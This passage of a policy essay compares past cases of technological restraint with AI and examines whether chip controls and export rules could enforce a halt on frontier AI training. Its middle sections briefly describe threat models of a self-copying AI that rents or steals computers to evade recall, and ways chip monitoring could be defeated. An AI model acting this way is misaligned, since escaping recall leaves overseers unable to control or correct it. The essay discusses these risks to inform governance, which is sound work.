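People on every side of the argument about AI appeal to history. Grace cites strep vaccines and human cloning, while Dafoe cites farming. Since every side can find examples, it is more useful to ask what the technologies people gave up had in common, and whether AI shares those traits.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, began collecting cases for this purpose in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. It therefore excludes a company that drops a product because nobody buys it, or an army that abandons a gun because it keeps injuring the gunners. The decision-maker need not believe in the risk, which makes the project relevant to AI, because some developers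 think the danger is imaginary and would hold back only if others made them.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

The largest of the three cases the group has investigated is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, usually by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006 the subject was taboo among climate scientists, who published only one or two papers on it a year. Then a prominent scientist, Paul Crutzen, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the annual number had risen to more than fifty. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to run outdoor experiments, but environmental groups campaigned against such tests and neither experiment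 took place. Governments would not use a method that nobody had tested outdoors, and opponents objected to the tests partly because nobody had shown the method to be safe.

The global benefit of trillions of dollars overstates the temptation, because no single country could collect all of it. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between 0.1% and 1% of the global benefit. Coastal cities could protect themselves with levees for the same money or less, and oil companies would gain little and risk a backlash.

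Restraint has also weakened since he wrote, and a taboo that lasted for decades seems to be giving way as the need for the technology grows. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, reports that a government-sponsored programme will support five small outdoor experiments. The start-up Stardust raised $60 million and planned outdoor tests as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). In October more than 250 people attended a summit on the subject in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) connects the new openness to the growing view that the world will miss its target for limiting warming. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly looking to the technology for a strategic edge.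 However, Church (2026), who campaigns for a permanent ban, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that the Council of the European Union called in April for a moratorium on deployment.

Nuclear power makes a cleaner comparison, because countries with access to similar reactors chose differently. In the companion study, AI Impacts (2023) notes that France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy closed all of its plants by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum, and in 2011 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour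 than coal. If the United States switched a fifth of its supply from coal, it would save

800 million MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year,

and avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and about 2,000 lives.

This restraint is weakening as well. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* attributes the industry's current revival almost entirely to AI companies' demand for power. The institute opposes the expansion, so it has a reason to stress that link.

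The third case, human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, was more a delay than a refusal. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can produce an answer in two months. An ordinary trial has to wait for people to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States about $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives, although another method gives only 20,000 lives. About 38,000 people offered to take part, but the only trial that went ahead took place after regulators had approved several vaccines.

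Heninger attributes the delay to the incentives of the ethics boards that approve medical research. A board is blamed if a volunteer dies but gets little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so it can turn down something worth billions without losing anything itself. An AI regulator in the same position might resist pressure that would sway a company or a finance ministry, but it might also block harmless work for the same reason.

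In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts acknowledges that its evidence is weak, mainly because it is unclear who could have captured the technologies' value. The real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies have less trouble capturing value, since they can charge customers for every use. Partial restraint was also more useful in the earlier cases than it may be with AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that cancels half its plants avoids about half the risk. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, partial restraint would not be enough.

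### Technologies that nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas, who collected the premodern cases mentioned earlier, thinks restraint is much more common than people suppose. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists modern technologies that governments considered and then delayed or dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

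Few people have heard of most of these cases, because weapons that nobody built get little attention in histories and some may have left no record. Maas therefore suspects that his list is too short. He adds that people explain such cases away by assuming that the technology would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

But he acknowledges that this explanation is sometimes right. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and DARPA's thinking machines were well beyond the computers of the time. The motives for restraint were also often mixed or unflattering. OGAS is a poor model for AI safety if rivalry between ministries ended it. Even a long list of cases can't show how often restraint happens, because nobody has a list of all the technologies people were tempted to pursue to compare it with.

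When nobody builds a technology, as with Teller's bomb, it is hard to know whether people resisted a temptation or never felt much of one. It helps to compare them with others in a similar position who went ahead. France's use of nuclear power shows that Italy gave up a technology that worked. The nuclear-armed states show that countries without the bomb are forgoing something other governments value highly.

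Some of the forgone technologies have also come back, which shows that a country can still want a weapon forty years after dropping it if its circumstances change. Maas counts nuclear-powered cruise missiles and space-based missile defence among those the United States gave up. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook, reports that Russia now claims one of its own nuclear-powered missiles flew more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025. It also reports that the Trump administration is planning a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

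AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and human genetic engineering as plausible further cases that the group has not investigated. Restraint held to very different degrees in these cases, so each is worth examining separately.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer governments prestige and protection against invasion. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). He expected 15 or 20 by 1975, according to a summary titled *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*. A 1957 American intelligence estimate had listed about ten countries that would join the nuclear powers within ten years. Fifty years later, fewer than that had done so, according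 to Pelopidas in *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies*. SIPRI now counts nine nuclear-armed states, the same number that Pelopidas gave in *Oracles of Proliferation* in 2011.

Restraint explains only part of the gap between forecast and outcome. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. Brookings (2016) attributes part of the gap to "overwhelming alarmism" and the rest to the intentions of the countries that could have built a bomb and their many reasons not to. The number of countries that started and then stopped is better evidence of restraint. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and says they abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built.

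Several things made nuclear weapons less attractive. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan much of the security they would have wanted from their own weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries help with civil nuclear power if they accepted inspections. Anyone who tried to cheat risked sanctions or an attack. They also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and fairly hard to hide. The existing nuclear powers had a selfish reason to enforce these restrictions, because each new nuclear state reduced their advantage.

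The states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and built tens of thousands more. About 12,187 warheads remain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed document. Nuclear restraint has therefore meant keeping most countries from getting the weapons, with considerable success, while the leading states continued their own programs.

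### Biological weapons

Biological weapons appealed to military planners as a cheap way to kill on a large scale, and several great powers had programmes to develop them by the 1940s. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them for deterrence. They also saw that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but set up no inspections.

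The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

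Alibek's belief was wrong, but no inspector could have corrected it. The convention worked for a country that had already decided the weapons were not worth having, but it did not stop one that disagreed. It did achieve something, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and those that have pursued them in secret have had trouble getting reliable results, partly because the know-how is easily lost. Still, the large secret Soviet programme lasted for about two decades.

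### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and they soon tightened the agreement to require a complete phase-out.

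Suleyman says that governments could ban CFCs partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed for refrigeration. Alternatives were essential, but the early ones were considerably more expensive than CFCs, which helps to explain why the industry changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer, could develop substitutes, but few customers would pay extra for them while CFCs were on sale. Once strict limits looked likely, a worldwide ban would create a market for its new products and stop rivals from undercutting them. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

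Governments also gave countries financial reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. The atmosphere could withstand a few years of cheating, so there was time to detect it.

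This is the most complete success of the four, and armed forces had little reason to object. The commercial incentive moved to the substitutes instead of disappearing.

### Human cloning and germline editing

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Human cloning seemed likely to follow. Whoever did it first would be famous and might find customers among infertile couples. Many countries banned human cloning within a few years. Biologists were used to limits, having agreed on rules for gene splicing at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human being exists.

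It is hard to say how much of the decision not to clone humans was restraint. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and a doctor with similar results in humans would have caused many failed pregnancies. Infertile couples already had other treatments, and a ruler who wanted better soldiers would have had to wait twenty years for the clones to grow up. Cloning is therefore the case most open to the objection that people turned down something they did not much want.

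Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, is more tempting. Parents might use it to prevent disease, and the tools have become cheap. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He seems to have expected admiration, so other ambitious researchers probably learned from his punishment to expect less reward for such work. But demand remains, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing. Screening embryos during fertility treatment already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease, so editing adds little for now. If it could reliably make children healthier or more intelligent, the ban would be much harder to maintain.

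### Suleyman's questions

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. He says containment is easier if the technology has a specific use, consists more of physical things than of information, stays expensive, has good substitutes, needs human operators, brings little strategic advantage, favours defence, and depends on scarce resources or skills. It is harder if a small actor can use the technology to do disproportionate damage.

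| Question | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Cloning and germline editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General or specific use? | Specific | Specific weapon, general skills | Several industries | Specific | General |
| Atoms or bits? | Atoms | Mostly atoms | Atoms | Mostly atoms | Bits, but training needs a lot of hardware |
| Falling cost? | Slowly | Yes | Already cheap | Editing yes, cloning less so | Yes for a given ability, no at the frontier |
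| Substitutes? | Partly, through allies | Yes, for nuclear powers | Yes | Mostly | Few |
| Asymmetric impact? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, in some fields |
| Autonomy? | No | Contagious agents spread by themselves | No | No, though edits are inherited | Yes, and growing |
| Strategic advantage? | Large | Disputed | Very little | Small for now | Large |
| Offence or defence? | Offence and deterrence | Offence | Neither | Neither | Depends on the field |
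| Resource constraints? | Strong | Weak | Few large producers | Moderate | Strong for training, weak for running |
| How far has restraint held? | Spread limited, arsenals kept | One huge violation | Almost completely | Cloning yes, editing broken once | Voluntary pauses only |

An alliance counts here as a substitute for a nuclear weapon because a government wants a bomb mainly to deter attack, and a powerful ally can provide some of that deterrence. How well the substitute works depends on the ally. Several European states are now interested in French or British nuclear protection to supplement America's, according to SIPRI.

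The strategic value of biological weapons is "disputed" because the two superpowers acted on opposite views of it. The American view, that the weapons had little value, looks better in hindsight, since the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from its effort. But someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would not care that the weapon was useless on a battlefield, and their equipment could be far smaller than a uranium enrichment plant.

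The entry for genetic modification is "small for now" because any advantage would take a generation to arrive, which would give rivals time to copy the method.

The entries for AI are split because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, while the finished model is a file that runs on few. The cost entry is also split because developers spend more on each new frontier model, while better methods keep making older ones cheaper to match. So AI looks fairly containable on these two questions at first, but less so each year.

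The questions do not deserve equal weight, so the favourable answers cannot simply be added up. CFCs could be contained despite their many uses because chemists could find a replacement for each use separately. Biological weapons have a narrow purpose and most countries have renounced them, but the equipment for making them is so ordinary that cheating is easy. Nuclear weapons confer a huge strategic advantage, but scarcity of materials still kept most states from getting them. Strategic advantage best predicts whether the leaders in a technology will themselves stop, since on this evidence they gave up what they thought they could do without.

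### The conditions that recur

In each case where restraint held well, people could get most of what they wanted in some other way. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with new gases, America's allies could rely on its protection instead of building nuclear weapons, and couples could screen embryos instead of editing them. General-purpose AI has only partial substitutes. A hospital may be satisfied with a system that only reads scans. But a company that wants software to do any office job, or an army that wants to plan faster than its enemy, is looking for a general system, and no narrower product can replace it.

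The most powerful supporters of restraint also gave up little, or even gained from it. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and the nuclear powers protected their lead. A leading AI country would also give up little, or even gain, by limiting the spread of its best models, but it would give up more by halting its own work. Fear played some part in most of these cases, usually fear of a demonstrated harm like the ozone hole, whereas the harm from superintelligence is still a forecast.

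Maas identifies three other features that helped states to give up a technology on their own. The payoff was distant and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, a single institution was in charge, and the public disliked the technology. He found these features absent or weaker in AI when he wrote in 2022. Public dislike has probably grown since. AI is no closer to having the other two, because companies earn money from every generation of models, and several companies in more than one country are competing to build the next. DARPA could end its programme with one budget decision, but nobody could end AI development that way now.

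The rules in these cases also survived violations: North Korea built nuclear weapons, factories in China released a banned gas for years, and He Jiankui edited human embryos. An agreement about AI could probably survive a few violations too if each only brought someone slightly closer to a dangerous system. But if one of them produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, there might be no chance to repair the agreement.

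Like the more successful cases of restraint, AI has a bottleneck. Nuclear inspectors can look for a physical material such as plutonium, whereas anyone looking for a Soviet germ weapon in the 1970s had to tell a vaccine plant from an anthrax plant without being allowed inside. Frontier training needs chips, which puts it closer to the nuclear case for now, although finding a data centre would be only the start of an inspection.

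## Whether control of AI chips is enough

Most plans for restraining AI start with chips, because chips are easier to control than money or researchers. Someone has to make, ship and install each chip, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a regulator can count the operations in a training run and step in early, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They admit that compute is only an indirect measure of danger.

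### The choke points

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories. The factory that makes the chips has to print billions of tiny switches onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which a lithography machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. ASML is the only company that sells these machines. It also services them, so a customer that lost ASML's support would have trouble keeping them running.

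Few companies can use these machines well enough to make AI chips. A rival to TSMC would need years and tens of billions of dollars to build a comparable plant. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

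A government that controls any of these stages can limit the supply of new AI chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a worldwide freeze on making them. A few dozen factories do most of the production, and rival states could verify a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. At the time, forecasters expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and a freeze would prevent most of that growth. Barnett and colleagues think a freeze might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough, even without controls on existing chips.

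### Where the chips are

A freeze would leave existing chips in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips by dealing with these five companies.

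Large sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

Most of the chips are in the United States. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* covers 482 clusters with known locations and puts 77.6% of their computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures by electricity, also puts China's share at about 11% and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. These figures probably make the chips look easier to find than they are, since a list of known clusters leaves out hidden ones. Epoch AI's estimates for China also exclude smuggled chips.

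So many AI chips are in use that even small errors in counting them matter. The hypothetical training run described earlier used 40,000 chips, or 0.25% of the 16 million in use, for about three months. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the world's AI chips, the missing 1% would be 160,000 chips, enough for four such runs at once.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for relying on a freeze alone. The chips already running could in principle do 400 of those runs at once. A freeze would hold back dangerous AI for decades only if such AI needed far more compute than that and researchers did not learn to use the existing chips much better.

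### Fifteen ways to lose the option

A government that doesn't want to restrain AI today might want to later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could make that impossible. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement, and he uses a halt of that kind as his model case. He argues that most of his analysis also applies to slowing or steering AI, because either still requires a government to know what large numbers of chips are doing.

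He lists 15 developments and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
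| Reversible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and some are debatable. For example, he rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The difficulty depends on where the chips went. If a government hid 50,000 chips in a military data centre, a later government could declare them. But if smugglers and small dealers had sold the same number to hundreds of buyers without keeping records, it might be impossible to find them all.

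Monitoring is "reversible" because governments have a crude alternative. If they stopped trusting the devices that report what a chip is doing, they could disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips were unpowered. But that would also end any useful work the chips were doing, making the restraint much more expensive.

The list is less varied than it looks, because eight of the other fourteen developments can lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett uses that term broadly, to cover a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. He treats existing models as safe enough to keep running, which is harder to accept if, as Amodei says, AI was already speeding up work on its own successors by the summer of 2026.

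### Preventing a model and recalling one

Barnett would rather stop dangerous models from being trained than control them afterwards, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

Suppose that training takes at least 10,000 chips and that the finished model runs on eight. If all 16 million chips sat in clusters just large enough for training, there would be

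16,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,600 places to watch.

In reality there are fewer, because many clusters are much larger than that and many others are too small. But the same chips could run

16,000,000 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000 copies of the finished model.

A government trying to stop anyone from building the model would have to inspect at most 1,600 sites, all of them big users of electricity. Once the model exists, the government might have to check every group of eight chips in the world to stop people from using it.

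Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save the model at intervals. A company that deleted every copy could not prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and thinks that training such a model should at least lead to monitoring of what its developer runs.

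A model would be hardest to recall if it could rent or steal computers and copy itself onto them. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

Once a model's weights are published, recalling them is just as hopeless, even if the model does nothing to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the models anyone can obtain lag the leading ones by at most a few months, and ChinaTalk estimates a lag of six or seven months for Chinese companies. Both estimates are for general ability, and the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

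If the leading AI company is about half a year ahead of its competitors, withholding a dangerous model gives defenders about that long to prepare. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. Once competitors catch up, safety depends on whether they also hold back. Chip controls could help by keeping them from training an equivalent model, but the controls would have to take effect within that half year. A limit set below the dangerous level from the beginning, and applied to everyone, would not have that deadline.

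The short gap is also evidence that a shortage of chips does not keep a competitor far behind. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best companies are only months behind American ones. They learn from American work and can concentrate their chips on a few models, while American companies also use theirs to serve a very large number of customers.

### How a limit loses its force

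Better training methods weaken a limit on compute, but how quickly is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 3-fold each year, but Barnett reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Barnett's range comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025).

Suppose that a certain ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the same ability takes 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations. The table gives the result for both ends of the range and for a sixfold rate in between:

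| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time to fall to 10²⁴ | Time to fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The last two columns use the draft agreement's upper and lower limits. 16 H100s can reach the lower limit in a week. The compute needed for an ability that now takes a frontier training run would stay above that limit for eight years at the lowest rate and for little more than two at the highest.

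After two years, the highest and lowest estimated rates lead to results that differ by a factor of 400. Researchers infer these rates from past models, which also differ in their data and in how much their developers trained them, so it is hard to isolate the part due to better methods. Even if the rate was high in the past, it may not last. A halt might itself slow progress, because some improvements come from large experiments that it would forbid, but a regulator who sets a fixed limit would still have to guess the rate.

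Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one with less compute. They note that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. But the panel would act only after somebody had shown that less compute was enough, and each reduction would bring more harmless computing under the rules. At the 60-fold rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would, two years from now, take about three chips running for the same length of time. Barnett concludes that if progress continued for long enough, perhaps until one consumer graphics chip was sufficient, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

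Like Scher and colleagues, he therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need limits on some research. One target would be distributed training, which spreads a single run over many small clusters. If it worked well enough, each cluster could stay below the size that attracts inspectors while together they exceeded the limit. Governments could lower the permitted size of a cluster, but they would then have more clusters to find.

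A new approach to AI that needs far less compute would be worse, because governments might have no time to adjust, though Barnett considers this more speculative. He is less worried about models that improve by working on a problem for longer, because reaching a dangerous level that way might still take a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

Nobody can say when any of these developments would pass the point of no return, so Barnett recommends acting early. That advice could justify almost any measure at almost any time, but most of his proposals are modest. He wants governments to record where chips are, talk to China, fund research on monitoring, and require companies to report dangerous abilities. These steps would help even a government that never ordered a halt.

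### The record of export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to stay ahead of it. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved a bill against chip smuggling, its chairman, Brian Mast, said it was "about winning the AI Arms Race". Even so, the controls are the best available test of whether a government can decide where chips go.

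American policy has been unsteady. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips by May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If China has 11% of the 16 million chips in use, or about 1.8 million, those sales would have increased its stock by about half.

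Hardly any of the chips the US approved for China arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that customers had received none by May, and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few. Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 purchases, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), and the company has since stopped shipping the chips.

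Chips also reach China illegally. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the company had complied with the law.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and says the company rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put it on a trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then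 the case had become a scandal, because Huang had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), American officials suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless.

Renting was an easier way round the controls than smuggling. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as American rules closed the Chinese market. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in these countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according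 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule immediately led Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to cancel a $150 million lease, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports.

The threshold is better suited to holding back a rival in a race than to enforcing a halt. At the speeds Scher and colleagues give, 750 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so they would be little help in matching the most advanced American models. But they would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days.

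Smuggling is a greater threat to a halt on AI training than to export controls. If smugglers moved 100,000 chips into China, they would shift less than 1% of the world's total, and America would keep most of its lead. Under a halt, 100,000 hidden chips could complete a banned training run in three hours. The record so far suggests that export controls can preserve a lead in compute, but does not show that governments can track chips accurately enough to enforce a halt.

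The two aims can even conflict. For a government trying to stay ahead of China, renting chips to Chinese companies is a loophole. Barnett, who wants to keep chips where inspectors can find them, would rather have small customers rent from large data centres than buy their own. A licensed sale also at least leaves a record of the buyer, while a ban that encourages smuggling leaves more chips that nobody can trace.

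Congress was close to tightening the controls at the end of 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by 4 December its leaders had approved three measures for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and would limit Chinese access to such chips in foreign data centres.
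- The Chip Security Act would require some way of tracking advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. American officials would negotiate with allies first and could then impose the controls on foreign companies such as ASML.

Tracking would help most with a later halt, but it is the least proven of these measures. The American chip industry calls the required mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. The industry has an interest in saying so, but Barnett and colleagues, who want such mechanisms, also rate location tracking built into chips as low in technological readiness. Nvidia announced in late November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where their chips are. Software can be introduced sooner than a hardware change, though Barnett and colleagues warn that it may be easier to defeat.

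### China's own chip industry

Huang's main argument against a total ban is that it would push China to build up its own chip industry. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but that does not make him wrong. A former congressman makes the same case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he helped Congress place commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and took business from the American industry. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

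That growth is consistent with his argument, but it doesn't show how much the controls contributed. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, so Huawei might have grown quickly without them. Chip counts also don't measure quality. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* (Tom's Hardware, December 2025) says that Chinese companies had worked harder on their own designs since the first bans in 2022, but that Huawei's chips were still behind Nvidia's.

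Beijing's response to the H200 is better evidence. When America allowed sales of the chip to China, Chinese officials considered requiring buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese chips, and the government later restricted purchases. If American bans were the main reason for China's push to make its own chips, permission to buy good American ones should have weakened it. China apparently wants its own industry whether or not America sells to it, perhaps because it has learned that Washington can reverse its policy. Ending the controls now would probably not remove that motive, even if they helped create it.

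The effect also depends on what America restricts. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while a ban on lithography machines limits how many advanced chips Huawei's suppliers can make for them. The satellite precedent fits finished chips fairly well, because other companies could already build satellites. It is a much weaker guide to extreme ultraviolet lithography, where ASML has no competitor and the technology took decades to develop. Restricting the machines still gives China a reason to build its own, but that could take many years.

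A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken any control America imposed on China from outside. It would be less of an obstacle to a halt that China had joined, because inspectors could count chips at a Chinese factory just as they could at a Taiwanese one, provided China let them in. Barnett regards the present concentration of chip production as an asset, since every new group of factories would be another source of chips to monitor.

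## Whether money and domestic politics can be turned

Controlling chips would be much easier if fewer companies were eager to buy them. A government could try to make reckless development less profitable through lawsuits, taxes, licences or conditions on public money. But legislators would first have to pass these measures, and the industry has a lot of money to spend opposing them.

### The size of the incentive

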